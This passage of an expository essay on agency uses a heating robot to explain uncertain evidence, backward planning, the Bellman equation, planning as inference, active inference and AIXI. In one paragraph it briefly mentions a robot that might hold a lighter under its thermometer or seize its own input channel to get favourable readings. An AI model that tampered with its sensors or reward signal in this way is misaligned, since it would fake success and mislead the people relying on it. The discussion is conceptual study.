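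Some shortcuts do not reflect the intermediate causes. If the tenant happened to be away on even-numbered dates during the robot's first month, a learning system could predict the tenant's presence from the date. The rule would fit that month's data but contain nothing about windows or thermometers. Successful shortcuts therefore implicitly reflect the real causes only to the extent that the data came from those causes and the learner had enough varied data to rule out coincidences.

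### When the observation is uncertain

All of these calculations take the reading as certain. But suppose the thermometer shows its reading on a dim display, and the robot has to make it out with a camera. After processing the image, the robot gives probability 0.8 to "cold" and 0.2 to "not cold". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965, with the example of looking at something by candlelight. If q is the new probability of E, then

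P_new(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E).

The rule is an average of the two ordinary Bayesian answers, with the new probabilities of the evidence as weights. For the robot, the new probability of an open window is

0.8 × 3/7 + 0.2 × 1/29 ≈ 0.35.

When q is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary updating.

Jeffrey's rule requires what philosophers call rigidity. Whatever made the agent unsure may change the probability of E, but it must leave P(H | E) and P(H | not E), the probabilities of the hidden cause given the observation, unchanged (Munk and colleagues). A weak battery in the display meets this condition if it has nothing to do with the window. Condensation on the display might violate it, because if damp air from an open window makes the display hard to read, the blur is itself evidence that the window is open, and 0.35 is too low.

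The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg objects that Jeffrey's rule is too rigid even in simple cases, as the Stanford entry describes. Someone looks at a jelly bean that appears red and becomes more confident that it is red. If they then learn that the lighting is deceptive, their confidence should fall. But learning about the lighting before looking would not have changed their view of the bean's colour. Jeffrey's rule, applied only to "the bean is red", can't produce this pattern, because colour and lighting start out independent and the rule keeps the probability of deceptive lighting the same whether the bean is red or not, so they stay independent. An agent can avoid the problem by including the lighting in what it updates, but only if it has thought of the lighting in advance. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) develops a more flexible rule for a related problem, in which learning that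 something is true also changes our view of what made it true.

"80% sure" can also mean two things. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) gives the example of a test for a disease that 1% of people have. The test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. A definite positive result raises the probability of disease to about 15%, and a definite negative lowers it to about 0.1%. If someone sees the result in the dark and is 80% sure it was positive, Jeffrey's rule gives about 12%, while Judea Pearl's "virtual evidence" method gives about 3%.

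The two methods use the 80% differently. Jeffrey's rule treats it as the final probability that the result was positive, after all the evidence is considered. Pearl's method treats it as the strength of the glimpse alone, meaning that the glimpse is four times as likely if the result was positive as if it was negative. About 6% of tests are positive, so the glimpse raises the probability of a positive result to only about 20%. The robot's two answers are much closer, at 0.35 and 0.33, because "cold" readings are common.

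The right method depends on where the number came from. If 0.8 is the robot's overall probability after looking at the display, the robot should use Jeffrey's rule. If 0.8 is an engineer's measurement of how reliably the camera distinguishes the two readings, Pearl's method fits better. Munk and colleagues find the same ambiguity in physics. A table might list a ball's fall time as 0.5 ± 0.05 seconds, which could describe the probable true time or the error in an instrument that displayed exactly 0.5. In their experiments, choosing the wrong interpretation led to very different conclusions.

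The order of updates also matters in Jeffrey's rule. If one look leaves the robot 80% sure of "cold" and a second leaves it 60% sure, the rule ends with 60%, but the reverse order ends with 80%. In Pearl's method, the order makes no difference. Depending on order isn't necessarily a fault in Jeffrey's rule, because a final probability of 60% should already take the first look into account, but the rule doesn't include a check that it does.

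### The input channel

The model of a Cartesian boundary cannot represent the robot's probability of 0.8, because the history records either "cold" or "not cold". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that the standard picture does not allow doubt about the evidence, because it assumes an agent perfectly sensitive to some aspect of the world. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an update in two stages. First, the probability of the evidence jumps to 1, a change the agent does not infer from anything. Then the agent infers its other new probabilities from that change. In Jeffrey's version, the first stage can set the probability of the evidence to 0.8 or any other value, and the agent's reasoning does not explain why it takes that value.

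A modeller can make the observation certain again by moving the boundary. If the observation is the camera's image, the robot can be certain which image it received and uncertain what the display showed. The observation can also be the number 0.8 that the camera's software outputs. The robot then needs to know how often the software outputs 0.8 when the reading is "cold" and when it isn't, and it can correct for overconfident software. Ordinary Bayesian updating works again in both cases, but it requires a more detailed model of the display and the camera.

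This repair assumes that the signal arrives intact at some point. That is usually a good approximation for a digital robot, because error-correcting hardware can make transmission errors very rare. In a brain, each stage of visual processing adds noise, and there is no obvious stage at which the observation becomes certain. Jeffrey's rule lets a modeller describe such an agent without choosing a stage. But if "cold" and "not cold" remain the only observations in the model, the dim image is a leak, because it changes the agent's probabilities without being either observation.

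## Planning from a goal back to actions

After estimating the probability that the window is open, the heating robot still has to choose an action. It can choose "do nothing", "heat" or "shut the window and heat", but it can't choose the room's temperature directly, so it has to work out which action to take to get the warm room it wants.

### Asking what would cause the outcome

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, described how people plan backward from a goal. A doctor takes the goal of healing as given and asks what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until reaching something in the doctor's own power. The last step of the reasoning is therefore the first thing to do. If a step turns out to be impossible, for example because it requires money that they can't get, people give up on the plan. If several means would work, they look for the easiest and best.

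The robot starts its chain from the goal, a warm room. Sunshine would warm the room, but the robot drops that possibility because it cannot affect the sun. A running heater would also warm the room, and more reliably with the window shut. The robot's program can turn the heater on. The robot can't count on the tenant to shut the window, but its program can have the robot shut it. The search has now reached the Cartesian boundary from the outside, at two of the robot's three actions.

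Computer scientists call one step of this search "regression". Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization*, give a simple method for problems in which the effect of every action is certain. The planner starts with a list of the goal's conditions. It picks an action that makes at least one of them true and none of them false. It removes the conditions that the action makes true and adds the conditions that the action requires. It then repeats this with the new list until every condition on the list is true at the start.

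For example, suppose that heating always works if the window is shut and never works otherwise, and that the robot must be next to the window to shut it. The list begins as "room warm". Choosing "heat" as the last action changes the list to "window shut". Adding "shut the window" before that changes it to "robot next to window", and adding "drive to the window" before that empties it. The planner finds the actions in the order heat, shut, drive, and the robot carries them out in reverse.

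### Which way the search runs

This search runs backward in time, from the warm room to whatever would cause it. Inference can also go from effect to cause, but planning starts from an outcome that has not happened yet and works back towards the present until it reaches an action the agent can take.

Planning from a goal back to actions is the output half of the causal mirror. An idealised agent's actions would give an image of the future it was aiming for, just as its observations give it an image of the past.

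Forward simulation is a separate step that starts from an action and works out its likely results. An agent needs it because the backward search produces candidates without ranking them. "Heat" and "shut the window and heat" can both lead to a warm room, and the robot has to predict how often each will succeed and what resources it will use. The agent also has to predict how the world will change while it is thinking, because its action will take effect in that changed world.

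Many planning programs look for a plan by simulating actions forward from the present instead of searching backward from the goal. Ruml notes in lecture slides on planning that forward search considers only states the agent can reach, though many are irrelevant to the goal, while backward search considers only relevant states, though the agent may be unable to reach some of them. Helmert and Röger add that the two are not symmetric. An action whose effects are certain leads from one state to exactly one other, but many earlier states could have led to the same result, so a backward search has to keep track of sets of states. According to course slides from UMBC, backward search has fewer options at each step, but it is harder to estimate how far a set of states is from the solution, so most current systems search forward. "From effect to cause" therefore describes the problem that planning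 solves, finding causes for a given effect, but not the order in which every program does its calculations.

### Comparing the candidates

The robot simulates each action for both states of the window and averages the results, using its probability that the window is open. After a "cold" reading, for example, that probability is 3/7, so "heat" is worth

4/7 × 0.95 + 3/7 × 0.5 − 0.1 ≈ 0.66.

The other values come from the same calculation:

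| What the robot knows | Probability window is open | Do nothing | Heat | Shut the window and heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | 0.20 | 0.33 | **0.76** | 0.75 |
| "Cold" | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.66 | **0.75** |
| "Not cold" | 0.03 | 0.39 | **0.83** | 0.75 |

Without a reading, "heat" is slightly better than "shut the window and heat", but a "cold" reading reverses the choice. "Heat" is worth 0.85 − 0.45p, where p is the probability that the window is open, while "shut the window and heat" is always worth 0.75. The robot should therefore shut the window whenever p is above 2/9, or about 0.22.

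By the same formula, the best action can change while the robot thinks. Suppose, as before, that in any hour a closed window opens with probability 0.1 and an open one closes with probability 0.4. If the robot gets a "cold" reading and then thinks for four hours, p falls from 0.43 to about 0.21. "Heat" is then slightly better, even though "shut the window and heat" was better when the robot began thinking.

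### What a reading is worth

The robot can work out how useful a reading will be before it takes one. It will get "cold" with probability 0.42 and then choose an action worth 0.75, or "not cold" with probability 0.58 and then choose an action worth about 0.834. On average, it will score

0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.834 ≈ 0.80.

Without the thermometer, the robot would score 0.76. The difference, about 0.04, is the value of the information, so the robot should give up at most that much of its score for a reading.

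*Techniques for Engineering Decisions* (Gross, 2019) gives general limits on the expected value of information. This value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns, and never more than the value of perfect information. A robot that could see the window would score 0.83 on average, so perfect information is worth 0.07, and the thermometer's reading is worth a little over half of that.

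Information is worth something only if it might change what the agent does. If the penalty for "shut the window and heat" were 0.4 instead of 0.2, that action would be worth 0.55, and "heat" would be better after either reading. The thermometer would then be worthless to the robot, even though a "cold" reading would still more than double the probability that the window is open.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent has the right probabilities. If the thermometer jammed on "cold" and the robot didn't know, it would shut the window every time and score 0.75, which is slightly worse than it would do without a thermometer.

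### Planning over several steps

In a longer plan, the value of an action also depends on the situation it leaves the agent in. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, based his method on a "principle of optimality". Whatever an optimal policy does first, the rest of it must be optimal for the state that results. The agent can therefore solve the last decision first and work backward, which is called backward induction. In modern notation, the Bellman equation is

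Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₜ₊₁(s′) ].

Vₜ(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s at step t onwards. R(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a at this step. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and Vₜ₊₁(s′) is the value of being there at the next step. The sum averages these later values over the possible next states, and maxₐ takes the highest total over all actions. After the last step, V is 0, so the agent can calculate V for the last step, use it to calculate V for the step before, and so on.

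Suppose the robot has no thermometer and has to keep the room warm for two hours. It doesn't know whether the window is open, so it uses p, the probability that it is, as its state s. It plans the second hour first. The best action is "heat" both when p is 0.2, where it is worth 0.76, and when p is 0.1, where it is worth 0.805.

It then considers the first hour. "Heat" leaves p at 0.2, for a total of 0.76 + 0.76 = 1.52. "Shut the window and heat" leaves the window closed, so p is only 0.1 in the second hour, and the total is 0.75 + 0.805 = 1.555. The robot should therefore shut the window in the first hour, even though "heat" would be better if it were planning only one hour ahead.

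The alternative is to list every possible policy and compare them, which Bellman thought was often impractical. A policy assigns an action to every possible sequence of readings so far. With one reading an hour, the robot has nine possible policies for one hour, 729 for two hours, and almost 4.8 million for three. Backward induction instead compares three actions for each state at each hour.

This saves a lot of work only if there aren't too many states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that an agent facing hidden causes can plan using its probabilities for them, as the robot did with p, because these contain everything in its history that bears on the best choice. But it calls calculating these probabilities and the optimal policy "wildly intractable". The robot can do it because it has only one hidden cause, with two states.

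Backward induction produces a policy, which can respond to new observations, whereas a fixed list of actions can't. A robot that had to commit to an action before seeing the thermometer would be back to 0.76. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, found a related limit in active inference, which treats planning as inference. The standard version scores sequences of actions and can match backward induction only when the agent plans one step ahead, but a newer, recursive version can match it for any finite number of steps. They also trace backward induction to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies.

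An agent can also learn what to do without tracing the causes each time. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish model-based methods, which estimate how the environment works and then plan as if the estimates were exact, from model-free methods, which learn values or policies directly from data. Model-free methods have the same drawback as shortcuts in inference. If the cost of shutting the window rose to 0.4, a model-free robot would need new experience to learn to stop shutting it after a "cold" reading.

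### Whether the future causes the action

In *Saving Time* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2021), Garrabrant describes agency as "time travel" and an agent as a mechanism that lets the future affect the past. An agent chooses its actions by modeling their consequences, so in a sense the consequence causes the action, although the action comes first.

This can't be literally true of the robot. Suppose the reading is "not cold" but the window is open, which happens in 2% of hours. The robot heats, and the room becomes warm only half the time. The robot heats whether or not a warm room follows, so the warm room can't have caused the action. The cause was the robot's prediction, which it calculated beforehand from the reading and the numbers in its table. If an engineer changed those numbers, the robot might act differently, even though each action would have the same real consequences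 as before.

Garrabrant resolves the puzzle in a similar way. An abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice, and the choice comes before the actual consequences, so no influence travels backward in time. Aristotle also distinguished the choice that starts an action from what the action is for.

Garrabrant notes that his solution doesn't fit easily into the standard mathematics of causation, which uses Judea Pearl's diagrams of variables and arrows. If one variable is a rough summary of another, the arrow naturally runs from the detailed version to the summary, but Garrabrant needs the summary to come first. For the robot, a modeller can avoid this problem by treating the prediction as a separate variable, a state of the robot's memory.

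The comparison with time travel still captures a difference between agents and most other things. If the robot learned that someone had replaced the heater with a broken one, it would stop trying to heat the room. A rock rolling downhill follows the same course whatever is at the bottom. But the robot's action depends on the future only to the extent that the robot can predict it from its evidence.

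### Actions as a bottleneck

An agent can want a very detailed outcome, but it can pursue that outcome only through its actions, so planning compresses a whole target state into a choice of action. A tenant might want a room at 21 degrees with fresh air, dry walls and no noise. Each hour, the robot can only pick one of three actions, a choice that carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information. The heater and the air determine the rest of what happens in the room.

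The bottleneck limits what the robot can achieve. In any hour it has three actions, so it can choose among at most three probability distributions over what the room will be like. If none of them makes a warm room with fresh air likely, better reasoning won't help, and the robot would need another action.

The bottleneck also lets the agent ignore some details. When the robot plans for a single hour, it only needs to know whether p is above 2/9. It would shut the window whether p was 0.43 or 0.6, so working out which is correct would waste effort. The thermometer is a similar bottleneck on the input side, because it reduces the whole state of the room to "cold" or "not cold".

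### Four things a goal can be about

The backward search doesn't have to start from the state of the room. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes goals about the environment, the agent's observations, its internal states and its actions. The heating robot could have a goal of each kind:

- **Environment:** The robot scores 1 if the room is warm. It traces the causes of a warm room back to the heater and the window.
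- **Observations:** The robot scores 1 if its next thermometer reading is "not cold". It looks for causes of the reading, whether or not they also warm the room.
- **Internal states:** The robot scores 1 if its memory contains a high probability that the room is warm. Anything that raises this number will do, including an error.
- **Actions:** The robot scores 1 whenever it chooses "heat", regardless of what happens next. It has no causes to trace, because the goal is already something it can do.

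A goal can also be about both the environment and the agent's actions. The original robot, for example, gains a point for a warm room but loses points for certain actions.

The difference between a warm room and a "not cold" reading can matter even if the robot can't tamper with the thermometer. In the example, the reading depends on the window and not on the heater. Suppose the robot whose goal is about observations gets its next reading an hour later, with the usual action costs. If it does nothing, that reading will be "not cold" with probability 0.58. Shutting the window would raise this to 0.64, which is too small a gain to justify a cost of 0.2. So the robot does nothing, and the room is warm only a third of the time. If it could also hold a lighter under the thermometer, it might do that instead (agents that seize their own input channel are an extreme case of this).

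It is often hard to tell from behavior which kind of goal an agent has. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives the example of Alice, who cares about the world and refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. Someone could also describe her as caring only about her observations and intensely disliking the observation of entering the simulation. Both descriptions fit what she does, but the first is simpler. For a thermostat, a goal about its internal state is as simple as a goal about its sensor reading, because the two correspond exactly. A goal about the whole room fits less well, because the thermostat responds only to the temperature around its sensor.

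An agent may also act the same whether its goal is about the environment or about its observations because it doesn't know that it can fool its sensors. If a designer trains a robot in a room where warmth and "not cold" readings always go together, the designer can't tell from the robot's success which of the two it is pursuing.

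## Where inference and planning differ

Inference and planning both reason from effects to causes, so some researchers treat them as one calculation, in which an agent pretends it has already observed its goal and infers the actions that led there. The mathematics partly supports this approach, but a goal must affect the agent's beliefs differently from an observation.

### Writing a goal as a probability distribution

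A utility function gives each outcome x a number, U(x), for how good it is. If there are finitely many outcomes, a theorist can turn any utility function into a target distribution, P*, in which better outcomes have higher probability:

P*(x) = exp(U(x)) / Z.

Z is the sum of exp(U(x)) over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Let Q be the distribution of outcomes that an action really produces. The cross-entropy of Q relative to P* is

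H(Q, P*) = −Σₓ Q(x) log P*(x) = log Z − Σₓ Q(x) U(x).

The last sum is the expected utility, and log Z is the same for every action, so the action with the lowest cross-entropy has the highest expected utility. Cross-entropy measures how surprising the real outcomes would be, on average, to someone who expected P*. Maximising expected utility therefore amounts to choosing the action whose outcomes would, on average, least surprise someone who expects good outcomes.

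An agent that minimises cross-entropy does not try to reproduce the target distribution, P*. If a warm room has utility 1, a cold room has utility 0 and actions cost nothing, P* gives a warm room a probability of about 0.73. The agent will make the room warm as often as it can, not just 73% of the time.

An agent that did try to match the target would minimise a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same:

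D(Q ‖ P*) = H(Q, P*) − H(Q) = log Z − Σₓ Q(x) U(x) − H(Q).

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are. Minimising the divergence maximises expected utility plus entropy, so the agent gets a reward for randomness. After a "cold" reading, "shut the window and heat" makes the room warm with probability 0.95, and "heat" does so with probability 0.76. Without costs, the first action has the higher expected utility. But the outcome of "heat" is less certain, and adding entropy brings its total to 1.31, against 1.15 for "shut the window and heat", so an agent that minimises the divergence would choose "heat".

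If a warm room were worth 10 instead of 1, the totals would be 8.1 for "heat" and 9.7 for shutting the window, and the agent would shut it. Multiplying every utility by 10 does not change the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility, but it makes randomness relatively less valuable to an agent that minimises the divergence.

### Planning as inference

Planning as inference is a research programme built on this likeness. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, credit Hagai Attias with introducing it in 2003. Later versions, including one by Botvinick and Toussaint in 2012, add a variable or a likelihood that favours high-reward sequences of events.

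Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives a standard form of the method. He adds a yes-or-no variable, Oₜ, for whether step t is "optimal", and sets

P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)),

where r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. Rewards have to be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but a modeller can arrange that by subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them. The agent then assumes that every step was optimal and asks which actions it probably took. If actions have certain effects, the course of events with the highest total reward is the most probable answer, and others are exponentially less probable as their rewards fall.

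To find these probabilities, the agent starts at the last step and works backward, calculating the probability that all the remaining steps are optimal from each state and action. When the effects of actions are certain, the logarithms of these probabilities follow a rule very close to the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state it leads to. The only change from backward induction is that V uses a "soft" maximum, which is close to the ordinary maximum when actions differ greatly in value. An inference algorithm not designed for planning therefore does almost the same arithmetic as backward induction.

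### Active inference

Active inference, which began in neuroscience, makes the more ambitious claim that the same equations describe changing a prediction and acting to make it true. As the researcher Jan Kulveit explains to Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and can reduce a prediction error in either way. If someone predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea and they aren't, they can change the prediction or pick up the cup. Kulveit thinks neuroscientists largely accept that the brain predicts its inputs, but he calls the extension to action more controversial.

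In engineering versions of active inference, the designer specifies which observations the agent prefers. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses such preferences and notes that active inference needs no explicit reward function. This is partly notational, because a preference distribution can be proportional to exp(reward), and taking its logarithm recovers the reward.

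Active inference does add something when it scores plans. In Nuijten and colleagues' version, a plan's score has three parts, and lower is better. "Risk" is the KL divergence between the states the agent expects and those it prefers. "Ambiguity" is how unpredictable its observations would be even if it knew the state. "Novelty" lowers the score of plans that would help the agent learn about unknown features of its world.

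### When a goal counts as evidence

The likeness between goals and observations breaks down when the agent's beliefs are involved. Suppose the robot has read "cold", so that its probability of an open window is 3/7, or about 0.43, and it has chosen "heat". If it now treats "the room is warm" as evidence, Bayes' rule gives

P(open | warm) = (3/7 × 0.5) / (3/7 × 0.5 + 4/7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.28.

This answer would be correct if the robot had seen the room become warm, but nothing has happened yet. The robot has lowered its probability of an open window only because it wants a warm room, which is wishful thinking.

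The error can lead to a bad choice. If the robot assumed that heating would succeed in two successive hours with the window left as it is, the probability it assigns to the window being open would fall to 0.17. That is below 2/9, the level at which shutting the window becomes worthwhile, so the robot would no longer shut the window after "cold" readings.

Planning often requires an agent to imagine future evidence, and this need not distort its beliefs. If the robot turns on the heat, the room will become warm with probability 0.76, and the robot should then lower its probability that a window is open to 0.28. Otherwise the room will stay cold, and the robot should raise that probability to 0.88. It would be wishful thinking to use only the first case, but the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.43, which is where the robot started.

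Levine's equations contain this error in general form. Conditioning on success changes the agent's probabilities for its starting state as well as for its actions. His correction keeps the starting state's probabilities as they were before conditioning.

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026), the agent updates its beliefs about the unknown features of its world only on real observations, and holds them fixed while it plans. The stated reason is to keep the definition of "novelty" consistent from step to step, but holding the beliefs fixed also prevents this kind of wishful thinking. The drawback is that a planner with fixed beliefs can't anticipate learning anything.

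Their experiments show how much this can reduce an agent's reward. In one, an agent moves around a grid with three rocks, each good or bad. It can check a rock with a noisy sensor, sample it for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a reward of 1. Without the novelty term, every method they tested sent the agent straight to the exit. With it, the agent checked the rocks, retrieved 98.7% of the good ones and earned an average reward of 4.01.

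This is good evidence that the novelty term helps a planner that holds its beliefs fixed, but it doesn't establish that agents need a separate reward for information. The heating robot's thermometer was worth 0.04 without such a reward, because the robot worked out what it would do after each reading. A planner that did the same for the rocks would also assign value to checking them, though the calculation grows quickly with the number of unknowns. A reward for information can also give the robot some reason to give up utility for a reading even when no result would change its action.

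### Counting on luck

Conditioning on success also distorts an agent's view of chance. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain and another gives 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Their expected rewards are 1 and 0.6. Under exp(reward), the sure reward has weight

exp(1) ≈ 2.7,

and the gamble has weight

0.2 × exp(3) + 0.8 × exp(0) ≈ 4.8.

If the agent considered both actions equally likely beforehand, it infers that it took the gamble with probability 0.64. It also infers that the gamble, if taken, paid off with probability 0.83, although the true probability is 0.2. The very good outcome contributes most of the weight even though it is unlikely.

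Levine compares this to an agent that can influence the dynamics, the probabilities that actions lead to particular results, but is penalized for departing from the true dynamics. Such an agent would reasonably take big risks because it could make bad outcomes less likely, but real agents have no such influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the optimism as an artifact of exact inference.

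The standard repair holds the dynamics fixed at their true values, together with the probabilities of the starting state, and lets inference change only the policy. In the equation for an action's value, this replaces

r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))] with r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

where E is the average over possible next states. The gamble is then worth 0.6 and the sure reward 1. The repaired agent still gets a bonus for randomness, but only for randomness in its own actions. It chooses each with probability proportional to exp(value), so it takes the sure reward 60% of the time. If both rewards were ten times as large, it would do so 98% of the time, while the unrepaired agent would almost always gamble.

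*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the problem differently, by treating the policy itself as the unknown. It weights each policy by exp(expected reward). The reward is averaged over chance outcomes before the exponential is taken, so a lucky outcome can't dominate.

The amount of harm the optimism does varies between experiments. Nuijten and colleagues tested planning as inference with and without a correction for it. In one game, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only a small area around itself. The uncorrected version succeeded in 4 of 100 runs and the corrected version in 89.

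In a maze with a safe option and a larger prize in one of two places, the uncorrected version did better, averaging 0.33 against 0.18. It took the safe option every time, although theory predicts that it would gamble. The corrected version sometimes went for the prize, but never visited the cue that would have shown where it was. This result reflects the planners' inability to value information more than it reflects optimism.

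### Seeing an action and choosing it

An observer can learn about a person's reasons from their action, but the action doesn't change those reasons. Statisticians distinguish conditioning on an action, which means learning that it occurred, from intervening, which means making it occur regardless of what would normally have caused it.

Suppose the heating robot follows its best policy: it shuts the window after "cold" and heats after "not cold". An engineer has a log of its actions and of whether the room became warm, but not of the readings. When the robot chose "heat", the window was open only 3% of the time, because it chose "heat" only after a "not cold" reading, and the room became warm 93% of the time. Now the engineer removes the thermometer and makes the robot heat every hour. The window is open 20% of the time again, and the room becomes warm only 86% of the time.

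The window is a common cause. It affects the robot's choice, through the thermometer, and it also affects whether the room becomes warm. Judea Pearl writes an intervention as do(a), and with w for the state of the window, the two calculations are

P(warm | heat) = Σ_w P(w | heat) × P(warm | w, heat) ≈ 0.93

P(warm | do(heat)) = Σ_w P(w) × P(warm | w, heat) = 0.86.

Inference and planning differ only in the probabilities they use for the window. Seeing the robot heat is evidence that the window is closed, but making it heat does not close the window. In the log, "heat" earns 0.93 − 0.1 = 0.83 an hour and shutting the window earns 0.75. An engineer who confused the two calculations would therefore expect a robot that always heats to earn 0.83 an hour, but it would earn only 0.76.

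The robot doesn't make this mistake when it plans after a reading, because its choice depends only on the reading, which it already knows. The choice therefore gives it no further evidence about the window. Levine's model avoids the problem by giving every action the same prior probability in every state, so an action alone is no evidence about the state in which the agent took it. But this assumption fails for data from an agent that was already choosing sensibly. It also becomes doubtful for an agent that can predict its own choices, a case in which evidential and causal decision theory disagree.

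### Direction of fit

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the shopping list says "butter" and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and crossing out "butter" would not correct it. If the detective's list says "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should change it.

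Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's record, like a belief, should fit the world, while the shopper tries to make the world fit his list. A probability distribution can play either role, and its numbers don't determine which. The target distribution P* plays the role of the shopping list, and the robot's probability that a window is open plays the role of the detective's record.

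Filan raises this as an objection to active inference. Kulveit replies that an agent can work out which muscle positions are most likely, given that it will be holding the cup, and that this is ordinary inference. Filan then imagines a person who predicts seeing a cup and has a picture of one nearby. Looking at the picture would make the prediction come true, but it is not what the person was supposed to do.

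Kulveit also says an active-inference system would by default only try to make its surroundings more predictable. To get useful behavior, the theory adds "fixed priors", such as an expectation of normal body temperature, which evolution has set and evidence doesn't revise. When the body gets cold, the expectation stays the same, so the person has to put on a sweater. Kulveit calls the name unfortunate because evidence normally changes a prior.

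A fixed prior is a goal in the form of a belief. Calling it "fixed" brings direction of fit back into the theory, because the agent acts to make the prior true instead of revising it to fit the evidence. The agent also has to keep the fixed prior from altering its other beliefs. If the robot had a fixed belief that the room will be warm and reasoned from it freely, it would again conclude that the window is probably closed. Brains may still use similar machinery for perception and action, as active inference claims, but that machinery has to treat the two kinds of prediction differently.

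### Planning as its own type of inference

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) treats planning as a distinct type of inference. It describes each type as a search for the distribution that maximizes the sum of two terms. The first term, which is the same for every type, measures how well the distribution fits the agent's model of the world and its rewards. The second is an entropy term, and the types differ only in which uncertainty it counts. Ordinary inference counts uncertainty about both the agent's actions and the world's responses, while planning counts only uncertainty about the world's responses.

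This doesn't remove the preference for gambles by itself. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues multiply rewards by a number λ and score each policy by

(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)],

where R is the total reward. With λ = 1, the gamble from before scores 1.57 and beats the sure reward of 1. With λ = 0.1, it scores 0.68, and as λ approaches zero its score approaches the expected reward of 0.6.

When nothing in the world is random, planning gives the same answer as two familiar types of inference, one that finds the single best course of events and one that finds the best fixed list of actions. When outcomes are random, the answers can differ, because the first type can assume lucky outcomes and the second can't adjust the actions to what happens.

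In tests on 5,000 small artificial problems, an approximate version of planning inference beat all the other types of inference when the world was very random. When the world was nearly predictable, exact versions of the two familiar types did better than the approximation.

The backward calculation survives in all of this. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues adapted belief propagation, an inference algorithm that passes messages between related variables, and in ordinary decision problems its backward messages are the values in the Bellman equation. An agent can use one model of the world and much of the same software for inference and planning. But in planning, it has to take a maximum over what it controls and an average over everything else. For the heating robot, the highest possible score depends on where the maximum goes:

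| What the calculation treats as the robot's choice | Highest score |
|---|---|
| One action for every hour | 0.76 |
| An action for each reading | 0.80 |
| An action for each state of the window | 0.83 |
| The action, the window and whether the room becomes warm | 1.00 |

The last score comes from doing nothing in an hour when the room happens to warm up anyway. Only the second row matches the robot's Cartesian boundary.

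## Checking whether the boundary holds

A plan that is optimal behind a Cartesian boundary can fail if the boundary doesn't hold. AIXI is a useful first case for separating this kind of failure from ordinary mistakes, because its learning and planning leave little room for them. If AIXI would still do something foolish in the physical world, better reasoning of the same kind won't help.

### AIXI, the boundary model in its ideal form

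After each action a, AIXI receives an observation o and a reward r. Suppose it is about to choose its k-th action and cares about rewards up to step m. Its equation, which Demski and Garrabrant write on a single line, is easier to read in two parts. The first gives a weight, W, to a whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards:

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

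The second uses these weights to choose the action:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W.

Each program q is a possible environment. It runs on a universal computer U, reads actions, and writes observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs that reproduce the exact history so far, so AIXI drops a program as soon as one observation or reward contradicts it. The agent is not part of any of these programs, and its actions reach them from outside.

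Here ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight. Suppose only two programs fit the robot's history, a 20-bit one in which the heater works and a 23-bit one in which it has just broken. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. The usual reason for favouring short programs, given by Soares (2015) in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, is that long explanations vastly outnumber short ones, so any particular long one should get less probability.

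The second part is backward induction over whole histories instead of states. AIXI takes a maximum wherever it chooses an action and a weighted sum wherever the environment responds.

AIXI doesn't need an engineer to supply a table of probabilities. Ray Solomonoff, who devised the weighting, showed in 1978 that the predictions of a predictor using it converge to the true probabilities for any computable source of data. Under some assumptions, AIXI also earns reasonably good rewards in every computable environment. AIXI can still make mistakes even behind its boundary. Soares describes a button that subtracts 1 point when pressed, adds 10 points h steps later, and subtracts 100 on the step after that. A version of AIXI that always looks exactly h steps ahead will keep pressing it.

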